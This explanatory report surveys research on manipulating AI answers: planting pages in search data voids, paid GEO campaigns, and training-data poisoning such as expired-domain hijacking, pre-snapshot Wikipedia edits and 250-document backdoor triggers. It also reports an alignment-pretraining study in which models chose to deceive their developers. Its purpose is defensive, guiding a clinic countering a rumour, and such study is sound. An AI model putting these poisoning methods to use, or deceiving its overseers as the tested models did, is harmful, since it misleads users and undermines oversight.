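Guerra and colleagues tested how a single page could affect AI answers. They invented 56 claims covering the five types of data void and the fields of business, health, law, politics and technology, and had ChatGPT write a professional-looking page for each. One page explained why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were always red. Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 answers.

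Content from the planted page or a link to it appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. Both appeared in 144 answers, only the content in five, and only the link in seven. The count includes answers that repeated the claim and then cast doubt on it, so the 31% measures how often users would see the material, not how often a service endorsed it.

Where the page was hosted made the largest difference.

| Website | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
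|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old, indexed automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New, with pages submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The search engines had probably not found the pages in the bottom row, though the team couldn't track crawlers there. If so, the easiest improvement for a defender is to submit a new page to the search engines. The older site did about twice as well as the new ones overall, but it had no advantage in ChatGPT. Each row also covers different claims, so some of the gap between rows may come from the subject matter.

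Claims attached to recent events, or "breaking news", appeared most often, in 49% of answers. Loaded questions that presupposed a conspiracy had the lowest rate, 19%, and the other three types ranged from 27% to 33%. After allowing for the other factors, breaking-news pages had 3.6 times the average odds of appearing in an answer. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that conspiratorial wording makes models answer more cautiously, but they did not test either explanation. The events were mostly trade shows and conferences, and the questions were asked weeks later, so the 49% doesn't describe the first hours after a disaster. The one claim attached to a heavily covered story, the Epstein case, appeared in one answer out of nine. The clinic's rumour is closest to the loaded questions, for which a single page still appeared in about one answer in five.

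Sceptical wording did little to keep the planted page out of answers. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones. These differences are small enough to be chance, though the team's tests rule out only large effects, such as a halving of the odds. When the team worked two phrases from the page into each neutral question, the rate rose from 31% to 39%.

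Of the 149 answers that used the planted content, only 40 (27%) contained any warning, such as a remark that nobody had confirmed the claim. A sceptical tone did raise the share with a warning, from 16% for neutral questions to 41%. Overall, neutral questions produced planted content without a warning 25% of the time and sceptical ones 15% of the time, so asking sceptically helps a parent somewhat but is not a reliable safeguard.

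### What twenty posts add to one

Guerra and colleagues tested only one page per claim. They describe their result as a lower bound and leave coordinated campaigns to later work. The best field data on the effect of publishing more articles come from Liu and colleagues, who invented six pieces of futuristic equipment, including a backpack, a helmet and a brain chip. They published one to 20 articles about each, all on one often-cited website, and counted citations across the ten services. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

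| Posts | Citations | Citations per post | Extra citations per added post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 | 37 |
| 5 | 65 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 | 6 |

Twenty times as many posts came with 5.3 times as many citations, but the figures in the last column don't show the steady fall expected from ordinary diminishing returns. The second post seems to add 37 citations and the next three hardly any, while the last five seem to add more per post than any other group after the second post.

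The most likely reason is that each row is a different subject. The backpack had one article and the brain chip had 20, and the team published them at different times. The jump from 24 to 61 may have occurred because services recognise the helmet more easily than the backpack, and not because of the second post. Liu and colleagues chose this design because, if they had added posts to one topic over several days, they could not have separated the effect of more posts from the effect of services having more time to find them. Because of the design's limits, they call the increase an association. A better test would use several subjects at each level and assign them at random.

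Counting citations may also overstate the effect of publishing more posts. Each linked page counts as one citation, so an answer that links to four of the posts counts four times. The team put five questions on each subject to ten services. If the team did this once, each subject had 50 answers, and 24 of them linked to the single post about the backpack. Twenty posts could then have reached at most about twice as many answers, so much of the rise to 128 citations must come from answers that linked to several posts. Four links in one answer may make a claim look better supported, but they don't mean that four times as many people saw it.

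The effect of adding posts also varied by service. Grok's citations rose with each increase, while Wenxin's and Doubao's peaked at 15 posts. Google's AI search cited only the subjects with the fewest posts, perhaps because it treated batches of similar articles as spam, though nobody tested this. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the posts.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, ran a laboratory test of the last step of AI search, in which the model reads the search results. They saved real results for 225 products, replaced the leading brand name in some of the pages with a fake one, and asked 12 models for recommendations. When only the top page was altered, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand for 27% of products. When the altered page was further down, the rates were only 1% to 4%. When the top three pages were altered, the average across all 12 models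 was 43%. Because the products and the other pages stayed the same, the difference comes from the altered pages.

So more pages can change an answer once they are retrieved, especially if they are at the top of the results. These findings don't show how many pages someone must publish to get three of them retrieved. Each alteration also removed a real brand from a page, which a new post on the web can't do. How much first place matters may depend on the model or the set-up, since the sandbox tests by Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of position on Gemini 3 Flash.

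### One well-placed post against forty others

Before publishing anything, Liu and colleagues mapped where the ten services get their sources by asking 120 questions and recording 17,211 citations. A service's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 21% and 71% of its citations. On average, about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. Any two services' top-20 lists typically had only six or seven sites in common. Ownership seems to matter too, since Wenxin cited sites belonging to its owner, Baidu, almost 14 times as often as the other services did.

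To test whether the choice of site matters, the team wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The articles in a pair had the same structure, length and timing but different markers. One went on a site the services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to be cited or to have its marker appear in an answer. If the site made no difference, that would happen one time in 32.

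The team then kept adding posts on the less-cited sites. On the most successful of these, it took 20 posts before any service cited one. On the least successful, a blog the team hosted itself, 40 posts got no citations within a week. These numbers don't show how many posts on a less-cited site generally match one on a more-cited site, because each pair involved a different destination and a different site.

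The blog failed, yet Guerra and colleagues got single pages on new websites into 29% of answers. But they had submitted those pages to Google by hand, waited 25 days rather than a week, and asked about claims that no other page contained. The forty posts on an obscure blog may therefore have failed partly because search engines had not yet indexed them. A clinic website that has been online for years is in a better position than either team's new sites, though nobody has tested clinics.

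Publishing on a well-known site is not enough to get a page cited. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) followed 468,037 citations in answers to commercial questions over 90 days. In their main data, collected over home internet connections in the United States, only 13% of the variation in how often services cited a page was between websites, and the rest was between pages of the same website. Citation depended more on whether the service's own search found the page than on the page's measurable features. For ChatGPT, being found explained 32% of the differences between pages of one site, while measurable features explained 2.8%.

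Chen and Koudas found that common GEO techniques, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions, made no reliable difference within a single site. The techniques seemed to work across all pages only because popular sites use them more. Pages whose title and paragraphs closely matched people's questions were cited more, by about 15% for a typical increase in closeness. Guerra and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from adding statistics, an early summary and similar features, although only ten of their 56 pages lacked them. Good placement therefore means putting a page that answers the actual question on a site the service already searches.

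### After the posts come down

Liu and colleagues kept asking about their first three topics for 15 days and deleted all 27 posts after the measurements on day 11. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao still cited the deleted posts about the protocol on days 12 to 15, and several other services kept a few citations. Citations for the programmers question had stopped by day 12. The remaining citations were probably due to saved copies and search indexes that update slowly. The measurements covered only four days after the deletion, so they don't show how long deleted posts continue to be cited.

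Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, warn in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that third-party copies, caches and later AI citations can keep false information in circulation after the original is gone. They suggest judging a clean-up by testing the AI's answers repeatedly over time and checking the state of the sources, because one answer without the false information proves little.

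The clinic's defender may get the hostile page removed and still see its story in AI answers for days or longer. Likewise, if one of the defender's own pages contains a mistake, deleting the page won't immediately remove the mistake from answers. Correcting the page at the same address may work better than deleting it, since the service can find the correction on its next visit, but the study did not compare the two.

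Content also loses its effect over time, even if nobody deletes it, so a page that changes an answer in March may no longer do so in June. Chen and Koudas compared citation patterns between fortnights. For ChatGPT, citations in one fortnight shared 40% of the variation among a site's pages with citations in the next, but only 14% with those in the fortnight ten weeks later. For Gemini, the figures were 47% and 29%. They attribute this mainly to the services writing new searches for every answer.

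### The trade in AI answers

Marketers already sell placement as a service. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 firms, whose advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They then invented a medical-imaging method, checked that no AI service had information about it, and paid a cheaper seller $14 to promote it. Within 28 minutes, the seller had put 13 posts on five public websites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. The accounts used had previously posted about unrelated businesses.

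This was one purchase about a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show how often the trade usually succeeds. It also doesn't show whether the number of posts mattered, because Doubao cited one post and the other 12 may have had no effect. The researchers could delete their own test posts but could only ask the seller and the websites to remove the ones they had paid for.

Most Chinese viewers first heard of the trade on 15 March 2026, from China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. Two AI models ranked it highly within days, according to Caixin Global (2026). Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) adds that the models were asked generally which health wristband to buy. Answers to such a question are harder to influence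 than answers to one that names the invented product, the kind Guerra and colleagues asked. But the insider staged the demonstration for television, and the reports don't mention how many questions failed to bring up the wristband.

The business continued after it was exposed. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator began a campaign that treats malicious GEO as data poisoning, and that the country now has voluntary standards on measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation. Beijing Youth Daily found that sellers had mostly changed their vocabulary, from influencing AI answers to "managing sources". One seller's employee said that news sites charge but carry more weight with the models, while self-publishing accounts are cheaper and suit bulk posting. A media executive told the newspaper that low-quality articles may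 be just noise even when an AI service collects them.

The trade's usual proof of success is weak. According to the same article, sellers ask an AI service about a product before they start, see that the brand is missing, and ask again afterwards until it appears. Suppose a brand already appears in 10% of answers. One test beforehand would miss it 90% of the time, and at least one of five tests afterwards would show it 41% of the time. A seller who did nothing could therefore appear to have succeeded in 37% of cases. A buyer would get better evidence by asking for the same number of tests before and after, and for the failures as well as the successes.

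Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the scale of such a business in *GEOHunter*. Starting from two articles they had paid for, they traced a network of accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to it. Nearly all the articles for lesser-known brands promoted ordinary goods and services. On one platform the accounts had a median of nine followers, so the articles were hardly aimed at human readers. When the team asked nine AI services the shopping questions that the articles targeted, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that could be checked came from the network, depending on how strictly the team attributed pages to it.

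Eight of the services named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category. That is a high rate for a niche brand, but it doesn't show what effect the articles had, because some clients may have been well known enough to be named anyway. A fairer test would compare the clients with similar brands that had not paid, or with the same brands before their campaigns, but the study does neither.

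A campaign for a maker of road bikes comes closer to proof. Since June 2024, the network had published 1,185 articles naming the client, many of which described the market as having "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin repeated that hierarchy in two answers out of three. The distinctive phrase suggests that the answers drew on the campaign, and 51 of the 98 sources behind them had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Road bikes are not a data void, so a long campaign can evidently influence an answer even on a well-covered subject. It is impossible to tell whether this took all 1,185 articles or only a dozen well-placed ones.

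### What volume adds

When a subject has no other coverage, the first well-placed page seems to account for most of the effect on AI answers. One post about the backpack drew 24 citations, and one page on an established site appeared in 56% of answers in the other study. More posts on the same site may add links and raise the claim's share of the retrieved pages, but the field data don't show that they reach many more people.

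Three pages on three sites that different services cite should reach more users than three pages on one of those sites, because the services read such different parts of the web. Extra pages also reduce the risk that none appears in an answer. Of the 41 pages that Guerra and colleagues placed on sites search engines knew about, eight never appeared in any answer. If such failures were independent, a second page would cut the risk from about 20% to 4%. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since a page often fails because of its subject or the way the service rewrites the question, and a second page would have the same problem.

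Publishing many pages could matter more on topics that already have plenty of coverage, because a single page is then unlikely to be among the few that the model reads. The evidence is also poorest for these topics. Nine posts on the programmers debate got into about 5% of answers in a week, while the bike campaign ran for more than two years with a budget that no clinic has. A defender who can't match that campaign should write about the narrow question on which the rumour depends, where one or two good pages have a realistic chance, and rely on existing coverage for the clinic's general reputation. Adding more pages makes sense only if repeated tests show that the services cannot find the first ones, or find them and still repeat the rumour.

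## Whether a flood changes what a model learns in training

When a parent asks a chatbot about the clinic and the chatbot doesn't search the web, the answer comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The clinic's pages can affect the weights only if a developer collects the pages, keeps them and trains a new model on them.

### From a web page to the weights

Suppose the clinic's supporters publish a thousand near-copies of one statement, and a second group publishes a thousand texts that report the same facts in different words, each with details the others lack.

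A crawler first has to reach all these pages. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that held text from more than 250 billion pages by February 2024, according to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It still misses many pages, especially ones that few sites link to, and it leaves out sites that block its crawler. A page's wording doesn't affect whether the crawler reaches it, so both groups should lose about the same share. The choice of site does matter, because a crawler may never visit a new website and so miss everything on it.

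Developers then filter the text to remove spam, garbled pages, writing that a scoring program rates as poor, and sometimes whole subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a training set with little discussion of AI by using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the text. A filter that rejects one near-copy of a text will reject almost all of them, while distinct texts pass or fail separately.

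Duplicate removal filters out far more copied pages than separately written ones. The software groups pages that share many short runs of words and keeps one from each group, so a thousand copies of a press release can shrink to a single page. Most texts that give the same facts in different words stay in, because they have few phrases in common.

Removing duplicates still leaves many documents with copied text. Waight and colleagues examined CulturaX, a public training set whose makers had already removed duplicates. They found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part, that shared long stretches of wording with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They compared the set with about 730,000 such articles, so more than four matching documents remained per article on average. Many of these documents probably escaped removal because they combined a copied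 passage with other material, and so differed as a whole.

The developer next decides how much of each source to use. It may use only part of the web text but repeat an encyclopedia several times, so a sentence on Wikipedia can affect the model more than the same sentence on a clinic's blog. Text used late in training also generally affects the model more than text used early.

The rates in this table are invented, but they show how differently the two groups could fare.

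| Step | Near-copies left | Distinct texts left |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The crawler reaches six pages in ten | 600 | 600 |
| The quality filter passes half of what it sees | About 600, or almost none | 300 |
| The developer removes duplicates | Between 1 and 20, or none | 300 |
| The developer uses a third of the web text | Between 0 and 7 | 100 |

Someone who wants to influence what a model learns in training therefore needs distinct texts, which are no longer expensive to produce. Tice and colleagues had language models write almost 15 million documents for their experiments. Duplicate removal is still a serious obstacle for a crowd that pastes the same message everywhere, but it hinders an organised campaign much less.

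### Altering a dataset for sixty dollars

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to ensure that altered material gets into training data. Several large image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user had to download the pictures. Some of the addresses were on domains that had since expired, so anyone who bought those domains could put different pictures at the listed addresses.

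A buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the image set LAION-400M, or of a similar set called COYO-700M, for $60 a year. LAION-400M has about 400 million images, so that share is about 40,000 images. To test whether so small a share mattered, the researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled the images they had targeted 60% of the time.

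Researchers have shown that someone could edit Wikipedia just before the site takes one of its regular snapshots. Volunteers might undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would still contain it, and developers train models on these snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues altered nothing that other people would download, and they found no sign in two datasets that anyone had used the first method. Maintainers of six datasets later adopted checks that compare each download with a digital fingerprint of the original, so the study is best read as a record of a past weakness. It also concerns access rather than volume, because the attacker takes over an address that a dataset already lists, whereas the clinic's supporters publish new pages and hope that somebody collects them.

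### Planting a response to a rare phrase

The most widely quoted number in this field is 250 documents. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a rare trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. They wanted each model to write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce nonsense.

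The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack.

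A simple count helps to explain why the extra clean text gave no protection. If *f* training passages continue a phrase in the planted way and *t* passages continue it in other ways, a model that merely learned the frequencies would give the planted continuation a probability of

*f* / (*f* + *t*).

Nobody else uses the trigger, so *t* is 0 and the result is 1, however much unrelated text the developer adds. But if 100,000 passages state a well-documented fact correctly, 250 false passages make up only 250/100,250 of the total, or about 0.25%. An attacker would need another 99,750 false passages to match the number of correct ones.

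Real models learn from a claim's context as well as its frequency, so a model may learn that a claim is typical of conspiracy sites without adopting it. They also need a minimum number of examples, which is presumably why 100 documents failed even with no competition.

A claim about a small clinic is more like the trigger than the well-documented fact. If the training data contains only 20 pages about the clinic's vaccines, a new claim, true or false, has little to outweigh. But a few dozen pages may be too few for the model to learn anything from, whereas in AI search a single page can be enough to fill a data void.

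In a second experiment, the planted trigger phrase made a model switch from English to German, and the effect slowly weakened as the researchers continued training the model on clean text. They didn't test whether either trigger would survive realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### Changing what a model believes

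Teaching a model a false fact takes more text than teaching it a trigger. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained existing models on 500 to 40,000 synthetic documents that treated an invented claim as true. The models typically began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 420,000 tokens in the 250 trigger documents. Adding more documents helped most with the more outlandish claims. The models also received this material in a separate round of training after the main one, which is a much stronger dose than the same pages scattered through a web crawl.

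Repetition could replace some of the variety. When the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, the model usually still learned the more plausible claims. There were exceptions, and for one claim the score on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 distinct ones. The researchers controlled the training set, so no filter removed the duplicates. On the open web, the copies would have to get past such a filter first.

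*Layer of Truth* (2025) found that repeated false statements could overwrite even well-established facts during continued pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model with new text. This fits the count above if the recent text matters most. New articles seldom restate what everyone knows, so an update may contain little text that contradicts a false claim, even if the original training data contradicted it thousands of times. A model that a developer updates often could be more exposed to a recent flood than one trained from scratch.

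The medical evidence is closer to the clinic's problem. In January 2025 a team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann reported a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular training set. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital system, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation made harmful answers significantly more likely. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

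The amount of text in 0.001% of a collection depends on the collection's size. In the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, it would be 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 5,000 short articles. In CulturaX, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, it would be about 126,000 such articles. The trigger study suggests that a fixed number of documents might be enough at any size, but its argument depends on there being no competing text. If other pages contradict a claim, the number of documents needed probably grows with the number of those pages.

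Oermann's team also found that the usual medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. A model can therefore score well on a general medical test and still give a dangerous answer on one subject, so the clinic's defender would have to ask a new model about the vaccine story directly.

### State media in training text

Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence that a real body of published material has reached models and affected their answers. They ran six studies because no single study could settle the question.

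The search of CulturaX found that state-linked wording was far more common in documents on politics than in documents on football or the weather, reaching 24% for one of the political keywords. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would have missed most of them.

The team then checked whether commercial models had been trained on such text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material and gave models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

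In the third study, researchers trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese text in its original data, on up to 64,000 more documents. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but the effect was weaker. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

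This shows that such text can change answers, but the setup exaggerated the effect. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese material that could counter the new articles, and the articles came last in its training. The 80% is also only how often one answer was more favourable than another, and the difference in tone can be small.

The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for other subjects. Questions from real users gave similar results when another model judged the answers. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, models' answers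 in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of propaganda from the effect of everything else people write in a language. People in a country may view its government more kindly, or censorship may have removed the criticism that would balance the praise. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six. That seems right, but we don't know how much of the effect comes from volume.

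The researchers expect influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few others use. A Chinese ministry easily meets the first two conditions, while an English-language clinic meets at most the second. A smaller study by the same team, on official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, suggested that public health bodies can influence models in the same way. A national health agency therefore has a far better chance than the clinic of correcting a general claim about vaccines.

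### Poisoning as protest

Some people now try to damage training data and regard this as self-defence. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement whose members want future models to learn from so much misleading material that people stop trusting the models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group devoted to the idea had gained 46,000 followers since January.

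The protest targets AI scrapers, which take people's writing for training. A serious argument for it is that companies have more reason to ask permission or pay for clean text when they can't trust what they take for free. People who can't afford a lawsuit may see no other way to pressure them.

In the movement's best-known success, members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this for a while. The summary probably picked up the claim by retrieving the posts, and it later appeared to have been corrected, so the episode doesn't show that the movement has changed any model.

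Critics object to the collateral damage, and the experiments partly support them. Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random errors in their training data but are vulnerable to small numbers of targeted errors. It is therefore easier for the movement to make a model wrong about one medicine or one person than to make it useless in general. The people harmed would be those who asked about that medicine or person, not the company that took the text.

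Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning works well and resembles brands' attempts to influence AI answers. Ford also thought that AI companies would tolerate some poisoned posts on Reddit because the site is still useful for training models on grammar, vocabulary and jargon. If so, the protest may not deter scraping. Reddit had taken no action against the group, which it considered clearly satirical.

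### Favourable stories about AI

Tice and colleagues used training text for the opposite purpose. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from the many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained on these and then told that it is an AI might behave as those systems do.

To test this, the researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary web text, one got text with most discussion of AI removed, and two got ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers.

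| Training text | Harmful choices, on scenarios the added documents covered | On other scenarios | On covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(The last column is for models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

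Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also helped on scenarios the documents had not covered. Text does not always push a model in the obvious direction. After post-training, the model with extra bad examples (third row) made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of the main training, the rate of harmful choices after post-training was about 42%.

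Late documents were also more efficient. Adding good examples only in a final round used about a tenth as much synthetic text and cut harmful choices to 1% before post-training. After post-training, the rate was about 9%.

The kind of writing also mattered. The team tried 5,219 works of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These had far less effect than the documents that explained directly what an AI did in a situation and why. Much of the fiction was scenery and plot, and its situations were less like those in the test. For the same reasons, a page that states what the inspectors found at the clinic should teach a model more than a heart-warming story about its nurses, though nobody has compared the two.

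These results come from small models choosing between two options, which is very different from observing how a powerful system acts. The added documents also lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers put the text into the training set themselves, so all of the roughly 7.5 million documents containing good examples, about twice what the Pravda network publishes in a year, were certain to be used. An outsider who posted the same stories online could not control how many reached a model, or when.

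### What a counter-flood can count on

A local group can't count on changing what a model learns in training. A thousand copied posts may leave one page in the training set, or none. Several thousand distinct, accurate texts would have a reasonable chance of teaching a model something about an obscure subject, but writing them would be an enormous effort for a clinic, with an uncertain result. A government or large news organisation that publishes for years in a language with little other text can realistically expect some influence.

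The wait is also long, because the developer has to collect the pages, prepare the data, and train, test and release the model. COYO-700M alone took nearly a year to assemble. It is sensible to plan for a year between publication and the first affected answer, though it could be much longer. The next model may then be trained on a different mixture of data and lose what the previous one learned. But old collections stay in use. Carlini and colleagues recorded at least three downloads a month of a dataset that was about seven years old, so a mistake in one of the clinic's pages could keep reaching new models long after the clinic had corrected it.

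Someone who wants to find out whether a model learns from text they publish can plan a test before publishing. The clinic could list 20 true, harmless and hard-to-guess details, such as the year it replaced its vaccine refrigerator, and check that current models can't supply them with search turned off. It would then choose ten at random to include in its pages and keep the other ten offline. When a developer releases a model whose training data ends well after the publication date, the clinic asks about all 20, again without search. If the model gets four of the published details right and none of the others, luck is an unlikely explanation, because four correct guesses would all be published details only about 4% of the time.

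A failure would be harder to interpret, because the crawler may have missed the pages, a filter may have dropped them, or the model may have trained on them without retaining the details. Looking up the pages in Common Crawl's public index would help narrow this down, although a page's presence there doesn't prove that any developer used it.

Even if the model knows the refrigerator's age, it may still repeat the vaccine story. The clinic should test for that separately, using the same neutral and leading questions each time, and compare the answers with those about a similar clinic that published nothing. Without that comparison, the clinic could credit its own content for an improvement that the developer made for everyone.

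A university or health agency with some computing power could get an earlier indication by using the method of the third study by Waight and colleagues. It would train one copy of a small open model on the planned texts and another on the same amount of unrelated medical writing, then ask both about the false story. The first copy would be trained on the planned texts last, so the test would show their largest plausible effect. If that copy still repeats the story, publishing the texts in the hope of changing future models is probably a waste of effort.

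## Choosing what to publish against a harmful claim

A local group can't count on changing what a model learns in training, so the clinic's defender needs a response that works through search. Besides publishing, the defender could ignore the story, try to get it taken down or ask the AI provider to correct the answer. If publishing is the right choice, the order in which pages go online may matter as much as their number.

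### A game between two publishers

*Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) models a data void as a game between a disinformer, who spreads a false story, and a mitigator, who answers it. Each player has a fixed pool of pages. On every turn, the players simultaneously add one page each or skip, and a simulated search engine ranks everything published so far. The player whose pages rank higher is ahead on that turn.

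The team built the pools from Wikipedia. They chose pairs of opposing articles, such as those on rationalism and empiricism, and gave each player the pages that linked to one article but not the other. They deleted both pools, which left a void around certain search words. The players then put the pages back one by one. Neither side's pages were false, and the team assigned the two roles arbitrarily.

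The search engine scored each page by averaging its relevance and its PageRank, both between 0 and 1. Relevance measured how well the text matched the search words. PageRank, Google's original measure of influence, counts the links to a page and gives more weight to links from well-linked pages. The cost of publishing a page was *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of its PageRank, because getting material onto an influential site takes more money, effort or access.

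The mitigator could choose pages at random, publish the strongest first (those with the highest PageRank), or look for the strongest pages for their cost. The last strategy ranked pages by

½ × (score − (cost − 1)/(*e* − 1)).

Suppose two pages both have a relevance of 0.7, but one has a PageRank of 0.5 and the other 0.1. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and their costs are 1.65 and 1.11. A mitigator who publishes the strongest page first starts with the more influential one. The cost-conscious formula gives that page 0.11 and the other 0.17, so a mitigator who uses it starts with the less influential one. With these weights, extra PageRank always adds more to the cost term than to the score, so the strategy prefers the less influential of any two equally relevant pages. It therefore favors low cost more than its description suggests.

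In the first half of the simulation, the aggressive strategy of publishing the strongest pages first did better than random publishing 95% of the time and worse 3% of the time. Even so, the disinformer finished ahead in three of the four contests. Once both players have published everything, the order no longer matters and the result depends on their pools of pages.

| Disinformer's pages | Mitigator's pages | Final ranking scores |
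|---|---|---|
| 32 on declarative programming | 39 on procedural programming | 3.04 to 1.36 |
| 119 on optimism | 133 on pessimism | 3.42 to 2.69 |
| 58 on rationalism | 117 on empiricism | 3.04 to 2.70 |
| 240 on classical economics | 90 on Keynesian economics | 1.41 to 4.97 |

The side with fewer pages won all four contests. That is too few contests to show that having fewer pages helps, but enough to show that page count is a poor predictor of the winner.

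Mannino and colleagues plotted the costs as curves and gave no totals. Publishing the strongest pages first cost the most early on. The cost-conscious strategy started more cheaply and had a weaker effect, though it still beat random publishing. Publishing the whole pool costs the same in any order, so the cheaper start saves money only if the campaign ends early. Under the cost formula, the most influential page costs at most 2.7 times as much as the least influential. For a clinic, getting national newspaper coverage is far harder than writing three blog posts, so the simulation probably understates the cost of publishing the strongest pages first.

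The team also ran the game on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that search engines use for direct answers. There, the quality of the available facts mattered even more than the strategy for choosing among them. In two of the four contests, the facts were so weak that choosing carefully gave the mitigator little advantage over choosing at random. Before planning a sequence of pages, the clinic's defender should find out whether anyone has strong evidence to publish, such as an inspection report.

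### Scoring a page of results

Mannino and colleagues measured each side's success by adding up 1/rank for all its pages. A page in first place counts as 1, second place as 0.5, and tenth place as 0.1.

Suppose a search for the vaccine story returns false pages at ranks 1, 4 and 5 and true pages at ranks 2 and 3. If each page scores 1 divided by its rank, the false pages total 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45 and the true pages total 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. The clinic's defender could try to get one strong page to the top or add five weak ones below the existing results.

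| | False pages at ranks | True pages at ranks | False score | True score | True pages in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 2 |
| One strong true page enters at rank 1 | 2, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.87 | 1.58 | 3 |
| Five weak true pages enter at ranks 6 to 10 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 6 to 10 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 2 |

By this measure, the five weak pages give the true side a narrow lead. But the first result is still false, and an AI system that reads the top five results gets the same pages as before. The strong page changes the top five from mostly false to mostly true.

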